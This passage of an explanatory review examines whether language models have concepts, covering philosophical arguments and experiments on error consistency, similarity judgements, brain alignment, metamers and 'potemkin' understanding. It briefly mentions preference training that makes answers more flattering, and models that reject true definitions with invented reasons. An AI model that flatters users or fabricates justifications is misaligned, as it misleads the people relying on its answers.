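A current language model will say that a red kite is coloured, that it is not green all over and that it may look black at dusk. Models get some inferences wrong, and later experiments measure which. But they agree with us on enough inferences that we can't dismiss them, as we can an ordinary parrot, for failing to draw them. Researchers were already divided before today's models appeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some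 non-trivial sense.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) are optimistic that these models can learn meaning. They reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus listens in on two people's messages and learns to continue them. The octopus could not find a coconut if asked, because it has only encountered the word. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

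Piantadosi and Hill answer that the octopus is missing only part of the meaning. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be microscopic or exist only online, and we would still recognise it as a stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. They argue that a model that has learned these relations has part of the concept. It can learn them from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They do not claim that models have human concepts in full, and they treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

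Some of the evidence cited for shared concepts is about similarity rather than inference. In one study, a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, so that similar colours had similar representations. But "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and may also have similar representations, although "hot" rules out "cold". We therefore can't tell from similarity alone which words support one another and which exclude one another.

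Piantadosi and Hill also use "role" differently from Sellars. They mean the relations between a system's internal states, which are facts about what happens in the system, whereas Sellars and Brandom mean what one *ought* to infer. Even if a model's states were related just as a person's are, someone might still deny that the model was following any rule.

Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's theory directly. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that his theory suits language models because it starts from the norms of a public language and not from speakers' minds, so we can use it without deciding whether models have intentions. They look for norms in the training that follows text prediction. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each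 answer a score *r*. The probability it assigns to people preferring answer *w* to answer *l* is

P(*w* preferred to *l*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r_w* − *r_l*)).

If the scores are 3 and 2, this comes to about 73 per cent. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, without letting it drift too far from the earlier version.

If the people who compare answers reject "It is scarlet, so it is green", the model becomes less likely to produce it. But if they also prefer flattery, its answers will become more flattering, and the score doesn't show which reason led to a preference. Sambrotta concludes that the model learns only statistical norms, about which words tend to follow which, and that these differ in kind from norms of inference. That is hasty, since parents reward charm as well as good reasoning, and we don't conclude that their children have learned only how to please.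 *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's opposing view that this kind of training does bring models into practices governed by norms. His view is close to Sellars's own account, in which learners conform to rules because their trainers know them.

### Commitments and intentions

Sambrotta has a better argument for a difference between children and models. Parents adjust what a child says, but they also treat her as committed to it and expect her to answer for it. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when somebody objects, but says that they are simulating assertion. *A Categorical Analysis* similarly denies that a model which outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made a commitment it is prepared to defend. It adds that taking part in norms requires experience, and that human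 agents merely use the model within their own norms.

Since the chatbot already behaves as if it had commitments, what it lacks can't be a further behaviour. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts this. In his view, to be committed is to hold a position in a practice where people assess one another, and whoever holds it risks sanctions. He discusses research in which models estimate how much they know or detect, very unreliably, a concept that researchers have planted in their activations. These abilities are close to what Sellars wanted from someone who recognises the authority of her own reports. Fenoglio replies that the research shows only what causes the model's statements, and that no behaviour could show that a system holds such a position.

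A woman may reason about every case exactly as a judge would, but she isn't a judge unless somebody has appointed her, and neither her answers nor a scan of her brain would show whether anyone had. It is less clear that having a concept depends on other people in this way. If nobody holds a system to what it says, we may reasonably deny that it has *asserted* that a kite is coloured. To deny that it has the concept of colour, we need the further claim that having concepts requires assertions that somebody can answer for. Brandom accepts something like this, but when he explains what it takes to grasp the concept of a lion, he asks only that someone can tell some good implications from some bad ones. Language models can do that if it means sorting implications correctly in practice, but they may not if it means treating the distinction as binding on oneself.

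Sambrotta cites recent proposals that separate conceptual understanding from conscious awareness, including Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026). Sambrotta answers that models lack awareness and also lack the status of someone who can be right or wrong by a community's standards.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that models lack intentions. Their argument has three steps:

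1. Words can mean different things, and the speaker's intentions help to determine which meaning they have. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she intends decides whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning, except what readers give them by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them.

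Arai and Tsugawa reject one rival theory of meaning because it would imply that models' outputs mean nothing, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conclusion.

On their account, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and what she means depends on which one led her to speak. She doesn't have to think consciously about it. They argue that a model, by contrast, represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. That is true of the numbers that enter the network, but as Arai and Tsugawa point out, current language models adjust a word's representation to fit its context. The activations for "bat" deeper in the network can therefore differ between the two sentences. This removes one reason for saying that the model can't have two concepts, though it doesn't show that the model has them.

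Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. One might likewise say that a single neuron in Sita's brain has no way of knowing whether its signals concern bats.

Their reply to Piantadosi and Hill is stronger. Suppose a model uses "and" correctly, so that it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A from "A and B". An AND-gate, an electronic component, has the same structure, since its output is high exactly when both inputs are high. But the gate may just be controlling a light, without representing anything as true. We can even read the same gate as "or", by letting high voltage stand for "false" and low voltage for "true", so the structure alone doesn't determine which reading is right.

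This shows that a small pattern of relations does not determine a meaning. The problem is less serious when the pattern includes thousands of words, because a reading that fits "and" must then also fit "red", "tomato" and "ripe". That excludes many readings, though more than one may remain. Connections with the world would exclude more, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even a theory that bases meaning on inference needs them.

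### What would change each verdict

Piantadosi and Hill insist that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its design or training data. They would have to withdraw their claim about a model if its states lacked the right relations, however good its answers were. They can therefore agree with Block about the lookup machine, which gives the right answers without any such relations. They treat correct inferences as evidence of what is happening inside the model. Arai and Tsugawa are less definite, and grant that their proposal needs more empirical support and does not fit easily with how models process language.

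On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of Sita, a model would need internal states that correspond to expressions and represent what they mean. It would need separate states for the two kinds of bat, and the right one would have to explain why the model output the word "bat". Researchers can look for states that behave this way. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also maintain that any set of such states is open to many interpretations, so they could accept that researchers had found states that behave this way and still deny that those states were about bats.

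Sambrotta would require a system to undertake commitments and be accountable for them, and doubts that better answers alone could ever show this. *A Categorical Analysis* would also require conscious agency. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position among those who assess one another. If they could, a change in those institutions might give a system commitments it had lacked without changing any number inside it. In that case, no method of reading its internal features could find what Fenoglio thinks is missing.

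## Experiments that compare how models and people sort things

Researchers can measure how closely a model's labels and similarity judgements match people's, even if having a concept requires more than correct labels. A model and a person who are both usually right will agree on most items anyway, so researchers look at the model's mistakes to find out whether it sorts things as people do.

### Mistakes on the same pictures

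Suppose a model and a person each label the same 100 pictures, and each gets 90 right. They might get the same ten wrong, which would suggest that they find the same things difficult, or they might have no mistakes in common. Comparing their accuracy would not distinguish these two cases.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to tell these cases apart. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists developed for comparing people who rate the same items:

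κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two responders agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each gets 90 of 100 pictures right, the agreement expected from unrelated mistakes, calculated as before, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are both right on 84 pictures and both wrong on 4, their observed agreement is 0.88, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. κ would be 1 if they made their ten mistakes on the same pictures, and about −0.11 if they had no mistakes in common.

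Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. When two responders are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. We would expect a κ of 0.33, for example, if the model copied the person's success or failure on a third of the pictures and its results on the others were independent of the person's.

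Kappa does not account for which mistakes were made. If a person mistakes the outline of a bear for a dog and the model labels it "oven", they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. Ordinary photographs produce few mistakes, so the tests also included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these mixed pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. The networks made similar mistakes to one another, and κ reached 0.793 for a pair with 18 and 121 layers.

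Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. They considered similar mistakes necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, so they did not claim that a high κ would show that the strategies were the same. The sorting procedures Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always produce the same ordered list by different steps.

### What a low score can hide

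It is not clear that a network must make similar mistakes to people in order to share their concepts. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. They used 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. They then blurred the pictures slightly and retested the network without retraining it.

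| | κ with people | Choices by shape over texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Network, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Network, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

The middle column covers pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. Wolff and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that people take in little fine detail in a fifth of a second, so the blurred pictures were closer to what the human participants saw. The network's accuracy also fell to the human level, which may account for part of the improvement.

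The network had the same weights in both tests, so it had the same concepts in both, if it had any. Its mistakes became more like people's because it received pictures more like the ones people see. Similarly, a short-sighted man who takes off his glasses will make new mistakes about which animals are dogs, but his concept of a dog hasn't changed. A low κ can therefore reflect a difference in visual input rather than in concepts.

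A low κ can also reflect a difference in accuracy. If a model is right on 95 per cent of the pictures and a person on 72 per cent, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 23 per cent. Their observed agreement is then at most 0.77, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.698, so κ cannot exceed about 0.24. A model that is always right has a κ of zero with anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low figures from 2020 partly to such differences, and adds that κ is sensitive to a responder's bias towards particular answers.

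Small tests also make these comparisons imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimate that a test with 400 pictures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval about 0.2 wide around a true κ of 0.5, and they recommend using at least 1,000 pictures. When they recalculated earlier results for 52 networks, people were still more consistent with one another than the networks were with people. But the intervals of neighbouring networks in the ranking overlapped, so it was unclear which of two similarly ranked networks was the one whose mistakes were more like people's.

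More recent models do better than those of 2020. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 silhouettes. People identified 71.9 per cent of them, and 34 of the models identified more. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Four models equalled or exceeded this, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest value, 0.589. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both right about 81 per cent of the time but made different mistakes, with κ values of 0.460 and 0.329.

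With only 80 pictures, some of these differences may be due to chance. Agreement also varied widely around the human average, with κ ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 between individual pairs of people. On a different set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. The mistakes of some image models are now clearly more like ours than chance would produce, but the best results come from one kind of picture.

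### Choosing the odd one out

A label shows only which side of a boundary something falls on, so researchers use odd-one-out judgements to find out how people and models relate things within and across categories. A participant sees three objects, such as a dog, a cow and a spoon, and picks the one least like the other two. There is no correct answer, and the third object can change which similarities matter. The cow goes with the dog when the third object is a spoon, but it may be the odd one out when the third object is a wolf.

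Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them, so researchers collect a sample of judgements and look for a small number of dimensions that would explain it. They give each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, with one number for each dimension. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the lists for three objects, the probability that somebody will choose the third as the odd one out is

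P(third is odd) = e^(*x*·*y*) / (e^(*x*·*y*) + e^(*x*·*z*) + e^(*y*·*z*)),

where *x*·*y* multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, as before.

Suppose the two dimensions are "animal" and "metallic", and the lists are (2, 0) for the dog, (1.5, 0) for the cow and (0, 2) for the spoon. The product for the dog and the cow is 3, and the other two products are 0, so the probability of choosing the spoon is e³/(e³ + 1 + 1), or about 91 per cent. We would need another dimension, perhaps "found on farms", to explain why people single out the cow when the third object is a wolf.

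A program finds the dimensions from the recorded choices. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the formula predicts the choices as well as possible. It also penalises large numbers, so dimensions that contribute little shrink towards zero. Researchers name each remaining dimension only afterwards, by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million judgements from ChatGPT-3.5, which received the objects in words, and Gemini Pro Vision, which received them as pictures. The method recovered 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret. Objects such as animals and foods formed clusters, as they do in dimensions recovered from people's choices. But the models relied more on an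 object's category, while people tended to combine category with appearance.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite difference in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They studied VGG-16, an image classifier. It cannot answer questions, so they inferred which of three pictures it would choose as the odd one out by treating the two with the most similar activations as a pair. They recovered roughly 70 dimensions for the network and about as many for people. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's mostly concerned visual properties. Some of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but comparing them directly with the human ones revealed substantial differences in which properties of the pictures mattered.

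ChatGPT and Gemini relied more on categories than people did, and VGG-16 relied more on appearance. All three reproduced part of the human pattern. They could have had the same overall similarity score, which would not have shown that VGG-16 differed from people in the opposite direction from the other two.

Researchers can also train networks to make similarity judgements closer to people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then used its judgements to adjust several large vision networks. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including new judgements that ranged from fine distinctions within a category to broad ones between categories. They were also better at classifying pictures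 unlike those they were trained on.

As with Centaur, better agreement on the task the training targeted is weak evidence of anything else. The improvement on other tasks is more informative, because it suggests that the networks learned something general from human judgements. It also suggests that they lacked this before, although they could already label pictures very accurately.

Agreement on individual choices is still modest. *More Accurate, Less Human* included 500 trios of objects from THINGS and compared each model's choice with the most common human one. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 56.2 per cent. Always choosing the object in the same position would score up to 39 per cent, and because human choices are not fully repeatable, the highest achievable score is about 86 per cent. These results are compatible with the human-like dimensions that Du and colleagues recovered from much older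 models. A few dozen dimensions summarise millions of choices, so two responders can share a broad tendency to group animals together while disagreeing about many particular trios. For example, a shared concept of an animal doesn't help them agree when the three objects are a candle, a ladder and a trumpet.

### Predicting brain responses

Some researchers compare models with people's brain activity as well as their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that representations inside language models predict people's judgements and align with patterns of brain activity. It concludes that these findings "establish" that human-like conceptual representations can emerge from learning to predict text.

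Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, give a reason to doubt such inferences. They recorded a woman or man telling eight stories in Mandarin while a scanner measured the magnetic fields produced by the speaker's brain. They later played the stories to 22 listeners in the same kind of scanner. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, emotion and animacy (how far a word relates to living things). The analysis had three steps:

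1. Use the ratings to estimate which part of the speaker's brain activity goes with each dimension of meaning.
2. Use that estimated activity to predict the listeners' brain activity.
3. Subtract whatever the sounds of the speech could have predicted without the ratings.

The remainder measures how well a set of ratings captures the meaning that the speaker and the listeners shared. The human and model ratings both did better than random ones, and their overall performance did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.28). The predictions also helped explain which listeners understood the stories best, and did so about equally well with human and model ratings.

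Although the totals were similar, the patterns behind them differed. When Hong and colleagues combined where in the brain and when the predictions worked, a classifier could distinguish the human ratings from those of every model. The largest differences involved animacy, emotion and the social aspects of meaning. Models that they ranked as larger were generally closer to people, but not on emotion. All five models' emotion ratings also predicted some of the listeners' brain activity that the full set of human ratings did not.

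Two students can get the same exam total by answering different questions correctly, and something similar seems to have happened here. The study analysed only one speaker, and failing to find a difference in the totals doesn't prove there is none. The extra predictions from the models' emotion ratings might partly reflect noise in the human ratings. The study also tested the ratings models gave when asked, which may differ from whatever they use when processing a story.

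Models differ from people in different areas of meaning depending on the comparison. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models matched people well except on sensory and motor aspects of meaning, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or movement. Hong and colleagues compared how ratings predict brain activity and found the largest differences in social and emotional meaning.

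Geirhos and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in vision. They tested CORnet-S, which its developers called the best current model of part of the primate visual system because it did well on tests that included predicting how neurons respond to pictures. Its average κ with people was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. A network could therefore be among the best at predicting brain activity and still make much the same mistakes as an ordinary image classifier.

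### Pictures designed to break the agreement

People thought of the knitted shoe and the husky in the snow, but a computer can also search for telling cases like these.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for pictures on which two networks disagree. For example, given two networks that recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly, the search adjusts the pixels of an image a little at a time until one network classifies it as a 3 with high confidence and the other classifies it as a 7 with high confidence. A person who sees only one digit in the picture must disagree with at least one of the networks. On ordinary digits, both networks would agree with her nearly every time, so the test would give almost no reason to prefer either as a model of how she recognises digits.

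Golan and colleagues made hundreds of these pictures for digits and for small photographs of objects, and asked people how likely it was that each category was present. The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned what pictures in each category are like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. No network fully explained the human judgements.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) extended the method to text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*. They built pairs of sentences that two language models ranked in opposite orders of likelihood, and asked people which sentence was more likely to occur. Of the nine models tested, all old by current standards, GPT-2 matched people's choices most closely, but it still had substantial failures.

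Another way to find disagreement is to look for inputs that a network treats as the same and people do not. The idea comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for networks. They fed a network a natural picture or sound and recorded the activations at one layer. They then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. Later layers receive only these activations, so the network treats the new input like the original. If the original was a photograph of a dog, the network labels the metamer "dog" too.

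People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of networks, whether the networks processed sounds or pictures. Some changes to the networks and their training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. A network's success at predicting brain responses did not indicate how recognisable its metamers would be. The test therefore revealed a difference between networks and people that comparisons with brain activity had not shown.

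Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people could not. If a metamer contained a subtle sign of a dog that people miss, we might expect other networks to detect it. Their failure suggests that the metamer reflects a peculiarity of one network and has little to do with dogs. This weakens the objection that a network could have the concept of a dog and still misjudge pictures that look like static, just as a person who mistakes a well-made model dog for a real one still has the concept.

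The metamer shows that agreement between the network and people on natural photographs did not extend to all pictures. The implications for the network's concept are less clear, because the disjunction problem arises again. The metamer may belong in the extension of the network's "dog", or the network may have our concept and misapply it to the metamer, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### What a high score supports

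A high score supports a claim only about the kinds of input in the sample. A random sample of 4.7 million different trios of objects from THINGS would be a good guide to the rest of the trios in the collection, even though it would contain less than half of one per cent of them. It would be no guide to objects outside the collection. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested two image classifiers on photographs of rangoli, South Asian floor decorations made of geometric and floral patterns. Neither network had "rangoli" among its labels, and both scattered the photographs over many unrelated labels instead of consistently choosing one. Somebody who had never heard of rangoli would probably still notice that the pictures belonged together.

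The score also depends on the task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but it matched people's choice of the odd object only 40.4 per cent of the time, barely more than it could have scored by always choosing the same position. The correlations between the models' rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A researcher might therefore reach very different conclusions about how closely Claude Opus 4.6 sees objects as people do, depending on whether they ran only the silhouette test or only the odd-one-out test.

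The first result shows only that the model and ten people tended to make mistakes on the same silhouettes, out of 80, when choosing from 16 labels. We can reasonably expect similar agreement on other silhouettes of the same kinds of object. We would need other tests to predict how the model would classify a photograph of a dog in fog, or whether it would group dogs with wolves or with cows. None of these tasks requires the model to infer what else is true of something if it is a dog.

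## Experiments that test what a model infers with a concept

A teacher can test whether a student understands haikus by asking her to define one, pick out the haikus on a page of poems, write one, and complete one that is missing a line. The last three tasks require her to draw conclusions from the definition. For example, if a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, a poem with eight syllables in its middle line isn't one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks of this kind, which come close to testing Sellars's condition by behaviour alone.

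### Why a short exam works for people

Many rules fit the answers to any short exam, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one well-chosen question can reveal the misunderstanding.

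To make this precise, they take all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* of the concept says of each piece whether it is valid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions S such that:

if *f* is in H, and *f* agrees with *c* on every question in S, then *f* = *c*.

So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways, and a model interprets it in a fourth.

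| Poem | Person with the correct rule (5-7-5) | Person who thinks it is 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Model that uses 5-7-5 but rejects poems about buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about a frog | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5, about a frog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-7-5, about a bus | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The poem in the second row is a one-item keystone set, because only the person with the correct rule rejects it. The model also rejects it, but then gets the poem about the bus wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin" for a question that a model gets wrong after passing the keystone set.

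The keystone failed because the model interprets "haiku" in a way that no person does. Keystones are a valid test of language models if every way a model might interpret a concept is also a way a person might interpret it. An exam designed for people therefore supports a conclusion about a model only if we have some reason to think that the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

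Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, make a similar point about the American bar exam. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. A law student who scores that high usually has relevant experience and can handle new cases, but the same score may not indicate either in a model.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, because we normally trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Seven language models, all released by early 2025, defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways:

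- *Classify*: say whether an example is a genuine instance of the concept.
- *Generate*: produce an instance that meets extra conditions, for example that it involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- *Edit*: change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model then misused a concept it had defined correctly.

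| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports 55 per cent for classification because it doubles the failure rate, so that 100 per cent corresponds to guessing. It does not double the rates for generation and editing, and the models failed about 40 per cent of those tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it mistakenly halves all three rates.

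In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme required one. When asked, it answered correctly that its words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

They also considered whether a definition was too weak a keystone, since a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it. They therefore required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions without a mistake. The larger keystones helped only modestly. Ten in a row is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). But the models in the table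 were much less reliable than that.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken interpretation, or it might have no settled interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance.

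GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with each other 32 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 31 per cent. On game theory, Claude's rate was 52 per cent, about what random answers would produce. The average over all nine models was 11 per cent. The rate was only about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

These results are hard to reconcile with the formal definition, which gives each model a single interpretation *f*. If a model writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one, we cannot say which behaviour reflects *f*. The model may be better described as having separate abilities that involve the same word but are poorly connected, and for Sellars those connections are part of the concept.

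A model can, however, be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write poems that way and then approve them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself in this test, but it misclassified 24 per cent of the examples in the main test.

The paper's last test covers a wider range of subjects. When a model correctly answers a question from a standard benchmark, it has to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. It also has to add a subtle error to each answer and grade the altered version. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and graded that answer as incorrect.

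About 31 per cent of the grades differed from what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any case in which a model gives a wrong answer and approves it. But a disagreement may not reflect a misunderstanding of the concept, since a model may overlook a small planted error, or try to plant one and fail. This could explain why o3-mini rarely disagreed about its own examples but gave wrong grades 33 per cent of the time here, a result that puzzled the forum post's author.

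### Would people do better?

The forum post's main objection is that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply. A student may recite that an outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, and still fail to find one in a table of payoffs. If this is common, a correct definition doesn't establish that even a person understands the concept, and being able to define a concept but not use it isn't a distinctively non-human failure. Another objection in the post is that the study has no human baseline, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

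A baseline matters most for the psychological biases. To test classification, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority about 31 per cent of the time, but made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of biases. It may have understood the biases and read some posts differently from the psychologists. To judge whether it did, we would need to know how often a fourth psychologist would have disagreed with the majority.

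Some of the generation tasks were also hard for reasons largely unrelated to the concept. One asked for a game with nine outcomes, a specified number of them Pareto optimal, and no repeated payoffs. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but somebody who understood Pareto optimality might also get such a puzzle wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some failures came from not understanding the concept, but not how many.

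The study gives good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the concept altogether. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis despite a mistaken inference, and Brandom requires only that a thinker distinguish some good implications from bad ones. A model that classifies 72 per cent of examples correctly, where guessing would score 50, can make some of these distinctions.

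### Have newer models closed the gap?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on the models of 2026. The nearest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model had to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. Some models rewrote the question and then chose another answer.

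They adjusted the scores for chance with a kappa-like formula, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was 0.89 when a model judged its own examples of a concept and 0.67 when it judged its own non-examples. If chance agreement is one half, as on a yes-or-no question, the models disagreed with themselves about 6 per cent of the time on examples and 17 per cent on non-examples. The average of the two is about 11 per cent, the same as in 2025.

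This comparison is only rough because the concepts were different, and the average hides large differences between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91 on the two tests, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. Each model answered so few questions that chance could explain some of these differences, but the scores don't show steady progress from one version to the next.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' self-consistency with how many mistakes they reproduced from a doctor-checked collection of medical mistakes. More self-consistent models tended to reproduce more of them, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. This pattern appeared across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The study covered only ten models, so a few of them could account for the pattern. Some models may also tend to approve whatever they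 see, which would raise their consistency without improving their grasp of the concepts.

Some newer models have the opposite tendency. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words. Four of the five models they tested, including GPT-5.2, were good at spotting false definitions but also rejected many true ones, often inventing reasons. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers had expected the models to recognise the true definitions and miss many of the false ones.

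A responder who rejects nearly everything catches nearly every falsehood, just as R, who said yes to everything, accepted every good implication of "red". But part of the result may come from the wording of the published prompt, which has a slot for the definition but no separate slot for the term it defines. If the models did not see the term, they could hardly tell whether "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained" was missing something.

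Models also apply rules unevenly when they are not asked to define anything. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested whether models could infer a rule from examples and apply it to several new cases. The rules involved 16 abstract concepts, such as "above and below" and "same and different". Models often applied a rule correctly to one case but not to the next. The best model listed, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63.48 per cent, while the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B scored 10.50 per cent. These models were fairly small, so the strongest models of 2026 might do much better.

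On this evidence, newer models still have a gap between stating or producing something and judging it correctly. The gap varies too much across models and tasks to be described by a single figure.

### Finding the word from the description

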